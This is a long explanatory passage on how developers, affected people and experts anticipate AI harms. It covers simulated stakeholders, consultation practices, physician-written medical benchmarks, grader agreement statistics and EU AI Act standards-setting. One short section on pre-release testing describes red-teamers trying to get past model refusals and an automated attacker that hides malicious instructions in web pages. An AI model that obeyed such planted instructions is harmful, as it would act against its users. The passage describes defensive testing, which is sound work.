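Rating an output is easier than predicting a harm before the system exists. To compare how well affected people, developers and a language model predict harms, researchers would have to describe the same system to each, collect their lists of harms, and later check the lists against what happened. Few controlled studies have even collected and compared such lists.

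In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) studied the risks of companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. In eight workshops, 45 AI practitioners listed 244 risks without any prompting. The researchers also had language models play stakeholders such as parents, pharmacists and regulators and pass ideas to one another through a network. They generated further lists with simpler methods, such as asking a single model to answer as an expert.

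The models produced matches for only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44%), so a developer that relied on the models alone would have missed more than half. The network scored about 1.1 points higher than a single model on a five-point novelty scale. For instance, the simulated parent raised the danger that a child would depend on the chatbot and make fewer friends. But the comparison included only the matched risks, so it leaves out any idea that the models had and the practitioners did not.

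In a second experiment, 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams started from risks that the practitioners had listed, and six started from the same number of risks generated by the network. Every team then asked what would happen if each risk came true, and what would follow from that. The teams with the generated list identified more risks, especially ones that affect society as a whole. This is useful for organisers because a generated list is easy to produce and seems to help people think beyond obvious risks. The experiment does not show that models can replace people, because chatbot users did the work in all 11 teams. Zhou and colleagues present the tool as a complement to participation.

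Other researchers have used models in place of people. Rastogi and colleagues gave a small open model the same images as their human raters and told it to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Asian women in a certain age band. The average rank correlation between the model's scores and the real group's scores was 0.23 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), up from 0.02 when the model had no demographic information. Adding examples of real ratings did not improve the match.

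That model was far weaker than the best available, and larger ones may do better, but they would still need reliable human ratings to match. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), researchers tried to match a model to lay people's ratings of 234 scenarios. Only six or seven people had rated each scenario, and their answers varied so much that the team had to collect more ratings for the harms it wanted to study. Two Claude models also gave consistently lower scores than OpenAI's o3-mini, although all three models' scores changed similarly when the researchers rewrote a scenario. A developer could therefore rely on such a model more for comparing two versions of a safeguard than for deciding whether a harm is serious enough to stop a release.

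Researchers who build these simulations advise caution. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, warns against relying on such simulations where errors could hurt people. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) uses invented stakeholders to assess risks and acknowledges that they may miss the complexity of real situations. Even an accurate simulation cannot serve every purpose of consultation, because a simulated job applicant cannot refuse to take part, complain to a newspaper or come back in a year to ask what the company changed.

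### How often developers consult affected people

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including the White House, the OECD and Amnesty International. The two most common reasons for involving stakeholders, each given by 26 of the organisations, were to give affected people more power over decisions and to understand the setting in which a system will work. Twenty-two organisations gave the reason that it helps to anticipate risks better.

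The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. The most common reason for involving stakeholders was to understand their needs (58%), and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give affected people a say.

Participants were chosen to suit those aims. Typical users took part in 58% of the projects. Affected non-users took part in 11%, although 32% of respondents said their system affected such people. For the general public, the figures were 4% and 28%. Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it than other respondents.

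Most consultation came late, through tests of prototypes (42%) or of ease of use (41%). By then a company can still change the interface, but it has usually settled what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with users or affected non-users. Nearly all said managers or a client had set the purpose, and only three had consulted outside stakeholders to check whether it made sense.

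In the interviews, eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between stakeholders' answers and the company's commercial interests, and seven saw conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. Nearly half said the hard part was getting the company to act on what it had learned. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management was interested only in the bad press. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

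These percentages come from a small and unusual sample of 130 people, so four per cent is about five respondents. The researchers recruited 99 of them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. It had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on related skills and self-reported experience. Most respondents were men, and most lived in the UK. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it, so the true rates in industry may be even lower. The study also did not count how many concerns led to a change in a product, and its evidence on that point is limited to what ten people remembered and chose to report.

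### Consultation as cover

A company that has already signed the contract for a hiring tool can survey applicants and advertise that it listened. Critics call this participation washing, which *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) defines as using stakeholders' participation only to justify a design reached another way. The criticism goes back to Arnstein. *The urban right to AI* (2026), drawing on Costanza-Chock and on Sloane and colleagues, places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the tokenistic middle of Arnstein's ladder of participation when they come without enforceable rights. On this view, a bad consultation can be worse than none. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, concludes that sham participation can leave authority unchanged and even make it look legitimate.

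The same criticism applies to academic projects. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles on software made with outside stakeholders. In most of them, the stakeholders had no influence over the main objectives. Corbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder.

*ONION* (2025) distinguishes participation as work, in which people contribute effort, from participation as consultation, in which they give opinions without deciding anything, and participation as justice, which aims to correct imbalances of power. The DIVE raters participated as workers. They received $22.50 each, and their ratings may improve future image generators, but they had no say in whether anyone would release one.

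Defenders of consultation accept much of this and propose to change how companies do it. Kallina and colleagues, for example, want companies to start earlier, with a compulsory impact assessment at the very beginning in which the developer reports how it settled the system's purpose and what part the people most at risk played. But participants have less to react to when there is no prototype. Tantalaki and colleagues point out that many methods for assessing harm need a fairly concrete design, but by the time one exists the developer has committed money and has less room for fundamental changes. Short stories about possible faults, like the ones they used, are a reasonable compromise.

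Others would require the developer to answer each concern. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) argues that governance frameworks call for documents, impact assessments and monitoring but rarely tie what communities say to changes in the system. It proposes a ledger that records people's contributions and their influence, and would keep working when a product passes from one supplier to another. A ledger makes it harder to ignore a concern quietly, but a company could still mark every entry "considered and rejected", so someone outside the company needs to read it.

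The most demanding response is to share the decision with communities. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that they should help define AI's purposes and limits, since participation without decision power or follow-through easily becomes tokenistic. It also accepts that technical oversight and legal accountability may restrict what participants can decide in fields such as health care and criminal justice. A hospital cannot hand its legal duties to a patient panel, but it could agree not to switch on an alert system without the panel's consent. Participants also need to be able to say no, and *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) adapts questions from Birhane and colleagues to address this, such as how the process allows for disagreement and whether people could refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities.

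Sharing decisions is hardest with large general-purpose models. *ONION* describes a "participatory ceiling", a structural limit on stakeholders' influence over such models caused by persistent power imbalances. If a company builds its hiring tool on another firm's language model, applicants may win changes to the tool but still have no influence over the underlying model.

There is little evidence on whether any of these remedies reduces harm. Kallina and colleagues do have some evidence on what motivates companies to involve stakeholders. Only 28% of their respondents cited legal requirements, but those who did ranked them second in importance among their reasons. A legal duty might therefore work where advice has not, provided it specifies whom to consult. One interviewee had brought in domain experts "to give us their professional OK", and a company could satisfy a vague law in the same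 way without speaking to any applicants.

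## How domain experts write, run and grade tests

Experts contribute more when they turn their professional duties into test cases and scoring rules, try to make the system fail, and grade its answers than when they only give a "professional OK", because nobody else can check the judgement behind an OK. Health care offers detailed examples. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and the company works with more than 260 physicians to test the answers.

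### From a concern to a score

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how language models handle conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for its 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something a reply should or should not do and carries positive or negative points. A grader marks each one as met or not met, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains.

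Suppose a stroke specialist worries that a chatbot will reassure people who need an ambulance. The specialist writes a test case in which a man says one side of his wife's face has started to droop and asks whether she should lie down. The grading criteria might look like this.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Asks when the symptoms began | +5 |
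| Explains that these may be signs of a stroke | +3 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the symptoms pass | −8 |

A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available, here 18. A reply that tells the man to call an ambulance and explains why, but does not ask when the symptoms began, earns 13 points and scores 72%. A reply that explains the danger and asks about timing but suggests waiting scores 0, because the penalty cancels the points it earned. Without the suggestion to wait, the same reply would score 44%, even though it never mentions an ambulance. The specialist could prevent this by giving more points for the advice to call an ambulance or by making that advice a condition for passing.

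PhysicianBench, in which AI agents carry out clinical tasks in simulated patient records, uses the stricter rule. An agent passes a case only if it gets every checkpoint right. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 models on PhysicianBench and four other medical tests. The ten best models overall got about 86% of PhysicianBench's checkpoints right but passed only about 50% of its cases, so a supplier could truthfully quote either figure.

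The researchers left the original HealthBench out of their ranking because the eight models they tried on it got very similar scores. They instead used its successor, HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. It has 525 cases in which clinicians ask a chatbot for help with their work. Each model answered every case eight times, and another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers using the physicians' criteria. The table gives some of the scores from November 2026.

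| | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| Median of the top ten models | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

A score of 60 means that the replies earned 60% of the available points on difficult cases, after an adjustment for length, not that 40% of the replies were wrong. When the test came out, physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7 overall, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). The median score of the leading models is now above 43.7 in all four skills.

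A model can rank well overall and still be weak in one area. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth across all five tests despite scoring 21.0 for safety and ethics. The patient communication scores deserve less weight than the others because they are based on at most 32 cases.

Experts also write criteria for the health system they know. In the five tests, the researchers could identify a country for 338 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. Physicians wrote *ClinConsensus*, a separate test for Chinese clinical practice, with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. A hospital in a different health system should ask its own clinicians to check which criteria apply before it relies on a published score.

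### Probing models before release

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical staff, clinicians tested it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses as safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. About a third of that benchmark's cases came from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, which helps to explain the difference. A response can also be safe and accurate but lack much of what a physician would want in answer to a hard question. If each conversation contributed one response, about 28 were not rated safe and accurate, and a hospital would learn more from reading those than from either score.

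Developers need specialists from many other fields, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to test general-purpose models. An amateur cannot tell whether a fluent answer about a dangerous subject would work. Specialists can set realistic tasks, try to get past a model's refusals, and judge whether its help goes beyond what is already easy to find. Developers employ some of these specialists and hire others through outside firms. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal and external attempts to break the model's safeguards, including tests with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks.

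Government institutes do similar work. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The arrangement was voluntary, so the institutes depended on the developer for early access.

Software now does much of the repetitive probing. OpenAI, for example, uses an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in web pages and other material a model reads. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries. Specialists are still needed to decide which failures would be dangerous.

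### Measuring agreement between graders

Two graders can agree often simply because most answers are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If two graders read the same 200 answers and each calls 90% of them safe, they would be expected to agree on 82% of the answers by chance, so 82% agreement would score 0.

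| | Grader B: safe | Grader B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: safe** | 165 | 15 |
| **Grader A: unsafe** | 15 | 5 |

Two graders agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%. Each labels 180 answers "safe" and 20 "unsafe". If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The low value reflects a real problem, because only five of the 20 answers each grader flagged as unsafe were also flagged by the other.

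Kappa also depends on how common unsafe answers are. If each grader had called half the answers safe, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A developer should therefore publish kappa with the raw agreement and the share of answers in each category.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The graders, usually two per case, disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

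Most of the variation in physicians' grades, 81.8%, was specific to the case. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and differences between individual physicians for only 2.4%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause of disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed on borderline ones. They disagreed most often, in 30% of cases, about whether a reply had asked for enough context.

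Missing information or ambiguous wording in the test case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because these problems explained about 3% of the variation.

### Clinicians grading mental health replies

Psychiatrists often disagree even about patients they have met. Borgohain and Mariathas note that in the DSM-5 field trials, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28 for major depression. Someone grading a chatbot's reply has less information, because they can't see or hear the user and don't know the user's history.

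In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 replies from four language models. The researchers wrote the users' messages to cover ten dangers, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or going along with delusions. The psychiatrists followed shared instructions to score each reply on eight factors.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, below the common minimum of 0.40. On one factor, the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some also graded consistently more harshly than others, with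 average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their scores through different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A reply that immediately directs a suicidal user to a crisis line could therefore look responsible to one psychiatrist and dismissive to another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more graders or better measurement would not remove such differences. Three psychiatrists are enough to show that these differences exist, but too few to show how common each philosophy is. Intraclass correlation also falls when replies are similar in quality, so part of the low reliability may come from the choice of replies.

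Other clinicians have agreed with each other much more closely. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested VERA-MH, an open-source method in which simulated users talk to a chatbot and graders assess how it handles the users' risk of suicide. Three clinicians graded each conversation on five dimensions, and their chance-corrected inter-rater reliability was 0.77. But in 27.5% of their disagreements, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

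### Reducing or reporting disagreement

Clearer criteria probably explain some of this difference. VERA-MH asked clinicians whether the chatbot had carried out particular duties, such as detecting and responding to risk, while the psychiatrists scored broader qualities. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that in an earlier round of the project, fifteen clinicians matched one another's ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. The conversations also changed between the rounds, so the improvement cannot be credited to any single revision.

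Graders also benefit from discussing the criteria. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), ten clinicians compared their interpretations of the criteria in two sessions, then graded chatbot conversations with simulated teenagers. The sessions made the criteria easier to apply, although some difficulties remained. Discussion should come before grading, because graders who talk while grading may follow the most confident person. The *SAFE-Teen* clinicians graded independently and recorded their own answers before seeing the automated grader's verdict.

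When the disagreement is about values, as it can be among lay raters from different backgrounds, the developer should report the spread of views. If one psychiatrist scores a reply 5 and another scores it 1, the average of 3 reflects neither opinion. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) demonstrates an alternative to averaging that takes little extra work. Two clinicians labelled the same chatbot conversations, and the researchers recalculated every conclusion with the second clinician's labels. No conclusion changed direction, but one error rate moved by 9.8 percentage points.

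The developer still needs a rule for acting on split opinions. In the example of 200 answers, requiring both graders to object would flag five answers, while requiring only one objection would flag 35. For suicide risk, the second rule makes more sense as a trigger for further review, since missing a danger does far more harm than reading an answer again.

### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. This can clear up misunderstandings without letting senior people dominate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three rounds with 272 experts between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

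The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, and rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They also rated who was vulnerable and who was responsible. On these questions, the researchers counted a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

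The researchers published the spread of severity estimates rather than seeking a consensus. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments took no new precautions. These figures are the experts' beliefs, and the researchers acknowledge that specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records, and that worried experts may be more likely to volunteer. Only 20% of the 826 people they invited through their database and referrals took part. The rest of the panel came through a public form and professional networks.

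The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of its members were from Europe or North America, and only about 57 people were from the rest of the world. The smallest group that rated a single risk had 34 members, so about seven would have been from other regions if the proportions held. Harms that are mostly visible in those regions could easily get too little weight.

The panel's professional mix matters at least as much to anyone testing a particular product. Experts qualified with two years in a relevant AI research, policy or governance role, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. A nurse or credit officer without that background could not join, even though the panel rated how vulnerable health care and finance were. A hospital could use the results to check for types of risk it has overlooked, but its own clinicians would still need to write the tests.

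### Who chooses and pays the experts

OpenAI built HealthBench with physicians from its own network, ran its own models on the test and published the scores. In June 2026 it also reported that, in a comparison of 3,500 responses, physicians had rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those written by other physicians. The result may well be right, but the arrangement matters even if the experts are honest, because the company decides which specialties to recruit, which cases to keep and whom to hire again.

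Automated graders may also give models from their own company higher scores than they deserve. In *InclusionMed*, OpenAI models graded both tests of medical reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came top in that category. The same two models came eighth and ninth at carrying out tasks, where ordinary software did part of the grading. The gap may come from biased grading, or the models may be better at reasoning than at carrying out tasks. Having physicians and another company's model regrade a sample would help to show which explanation is right.

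Outsiders can check a developer's results if they have the test's cases and criteria. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test incorrectly. Independent researchers can look for such errors because HealthBench's cases are public, but only 104 of the 388 medical tests surveyed for *InclusionMed* came with enough material to reproduce them directly.

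Graders should also not know which system wrote a reply, a precaution the *SAFE-Teen* researchers took. Academic projects have conflicts of interest too. Both clinicians in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* belonged to the research team. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation.

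There is little direct evidence on how much payment or selection changes experts' grades. A developer could find out by asking its own panel and a panel chosen by a medical college to grade the same replies.

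## How domain standards are written and gain legal force

No company has to meet the criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench. Such criteria become harder to ignore when a profession, standards body, regulator or legislature adopts them, though some of these cannot punish a company that doesn't meet them.

### Kinds of rule

| | Who writes it | Example | What follows if someone ignores it |
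|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | The EU's AI Act | Fines, or an order to withdraw the product |
| Regulator's guidance | The authority that applies a law | The FDA's advice to test how at least 15 people handle a medical device | No direct penalty, but the company must satisfy the regulator in another way |
| Voluntary technical standard | A committee at a standards body | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | Usually nothing, unless a contract or law requires it |
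| Professional norm | A professional body | A nurse's duty to report dangers to patients | Discipline by the profession |

Standards also differ in what they require. A process standard lists steps, such as consulting nurses before switching on a sepsis alert and recording their concerns. A test method specifies how to measure something, such as whether to count sepsis alerts by hospital stay or by individual score. A pass mark sets the result a system must reach, such as the emergency team's requirement that its alert catch 80% of cases.

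A company can complete every step of a process standard and still sell a poor product. A pass mark prevents that but is harder for committees to agree on, because somebody has to decide how many missed cases or wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable.

### From request to legal effect

An international standard usually begins when a national standards body proposes a project and other members vote to start it. A European standard that supports a law begins with a request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, for standards to support the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for these standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

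The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, which sets out how a provider should run its quality management system. "Provider" is the Act's word for an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market.

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission names the legal duties to cover | May 2023, revised June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts on a joint committee, JTC 21, agree on a text | Until October 2025 |
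| Enquiry | National bodies collect comments from anyone interested | Draft dated October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC issue the standard, and national bodies sell it | July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission checks the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal | In effect 14 October 2026 |

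CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the vote, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives the date of legal effect.

CEN and CENELEC also allow a draft with a positive enquiry result to skip the formal vote, in which case the committee deals with any comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). EN 18286 still had a formal vote. But if a later standard skips it, a disability charity could point out a fault in the draft and the faulty text could still gain legal force.

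Before citing a standard, Commission officials check that its requirements are clear and its tests reproducible. Following their checklist, they also prefer requirements for the product over requirements for the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 does set requirements for the company, because the Act requires providers to have a quality management system. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a trial review of all the drafts in February 2025 had found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

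### Who sits on the committee

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that it had no official figures, but that according to a questionnaire within the committee, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

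Outsiders can't easily check either account. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. The questionnaire's majority also includes "independents", and the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. A reliable count of participants would still not show who wrote the text.

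Industry has good reasons to be on the committee. Its engineers know what a test can measure, and companies will be the main users of the standards. The Commission refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. But the committee also makes decisions outside engineers' expertise. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the European Ombudsman noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

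EU law gives a formal role to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. Some have influence. The small-business group chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The environmental group mostly follows the work without taking an active part. None of the four votes on the final text, since only national bodies do.

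Community groups face larger obstacles. A volunteer who joined JTC 21 when it began work in June 2021 would have needed to stay for more than five years to see its first AI Act standard take effect. The work also requires technical and legal knowledge, as well as money. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, and the consumer group €1.37 million. A separate EU programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts in digital standards, or very roughly €7,800 each. A local group of welfare recipients can comment during an enquiry only if it knows the enquiry is open.

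Secrecy makes this harder. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards, which are European standards written to support EU law, form part of that law, and that the public interest therefore justified disclosing them. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only after a standard has been cited, and that releasing earlier working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she still asked for more openness.

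### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42005 and certification

Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish the best-known AI standards that apply across fields. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers management systems. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct what it finds. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing effects on people, including when to carry out an assessment and how to record the system's intended use, foreseeable misuse, affected groups, benefits and harms. An organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to ISO/IEC 42005, which contains only recommendations.

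To certify an organisation, an outside auditor reads its documents, then uses interviews and records to check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. It shows that the organisation had working procedures for the activities it asked the auditor to examine, which may be only part of its business. It doesn't give an error rate for any system. The maker of a hiring tool could hold a valid certificate while its tool rejected good applicants with gaps in their employment, if staff had assessed the risk and managers had accepted it. A certificate is still useful to customers, because a company without named responsibilities or records is unlikely to find such a fault.

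The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the standard and the Act treat risk differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split among older standards. General management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so risk can include opportunities. Safety standards, like the Act, define it as the probability and severity of harm to people.

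The difference matters for a hiring tool. If the tool wrongly rejects an applicant who never finds out, the applicant loses a job, but the risk to the company's objectives is small. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse much of its work, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) points such companies to a mapping between their existing system and the Act's duties.

### The AI Act's high-risk rules

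The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, inform deployers, allow for human oversight and reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy. The Act does not say what level is appropriate. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the provider has met the matching legal duty unless they can prove otherwise. The standard remains voluntary,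 but a provider that does not follow it must show in some other way that it complies.

For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration. No outside auditor has to approve the system before the sale, so the quality of the standard matters more.

The committees writing the standards missed their first deadline of April 2025 and a later one, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By then, the Commission had cited only EN 18286. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development, but most of the published ones give no presumption of conformity with the Act. A draft standard on risk management went out for comment in May 2026.

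In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament and the member states postponed the high-risk duties, citing the lack of standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The change took effect six days before the first duties were due to start.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
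| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around them, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. A hiring company that follows EN 18286 today gains a presumption of conformity only for its quality management, which doesn't cover whether its tool is accurate or its data is representative.

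The postponement also exempts more systems from the new requirements. If a supplier first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

Providers and regulators will therefore argue about what counts as a change. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of a hospital triage system that its provider retrains every night for about a month after an outbreak. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy holds steady and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a new assessment, which the Act requires after a "substantial modification". Ferrario recommends that providers describe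 a system's purpose precisely enough to test and report its performance in a standard form, so that an auditor can compare versions.

### General-purpose models

The high-risk rules start from a system's intended use, but a general-purpose language model has no single intended use. It can draft a letter, rank job applicants or help someone write malicious code, and its abilities depend on the prompt and connected tools. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards date from before such models. They also find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

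The Act deals with this by regulating the model and its uses separately. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model has to meet the high-risk duties for the tool. The model's developer has had its own duties since August 2025, with extra ones if the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

No harmonised standard covers those duties, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. Providers can instead rely on a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has endorsed, to show that they comply, but the code gives no presumption of conformity.

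Much of the code concerns process. For example, one commitment requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no common level of acceptable systemic risk, and each provider defines and justifies its own.

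This gives companies a lot of discretion over their own limits. But a fixed threshold would need agreement on how to measure the risks, and Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus. A formal standard would also be slow to take effect. EN 18286 took more than three years from first request to legal effect, and several generations of models appeared in that time.

### General rules or rules for each field

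Supporters of general rules, which lawyers call horizontal, argue that AI systems fail in similar ways in every field. Bias, unpredictable behaviour and weakness against attack can affect a bank's model as easily as a hospital's. General rules also cover fields such as hiring, where no product regulator inspects the software before it is sold, and a company with customers in several fields need not learn a different vocabulary for each.

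The argument for separate rules is that each field has its own harms and its own experts on them. Medical device makers already manage risk under their own standard, ISO 14971, and a second set of tests and documents may add cost without making patients safer.

The 2026 changes moved the EU partly towards separate rules. Machinery now falls mainly under its own law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit particular duties under the Act where a product law protects people at least as well. Machine makers get a single set of rules, but protection against AI faults in machinery now depends on the Commission finishing the new requirements on time.

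General rules work best when they govern process. They can reasonably require any deployer to choose an alert threshold, record the reasons and check the results. But a single threshold would rarely suit every field, or even every hospital, as the sepsis model's differing thresholds showed. A field's own standard can specify how each site should set its threshold and which errors matter most.

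## Standards applied in medicine, banking, hiring and driving

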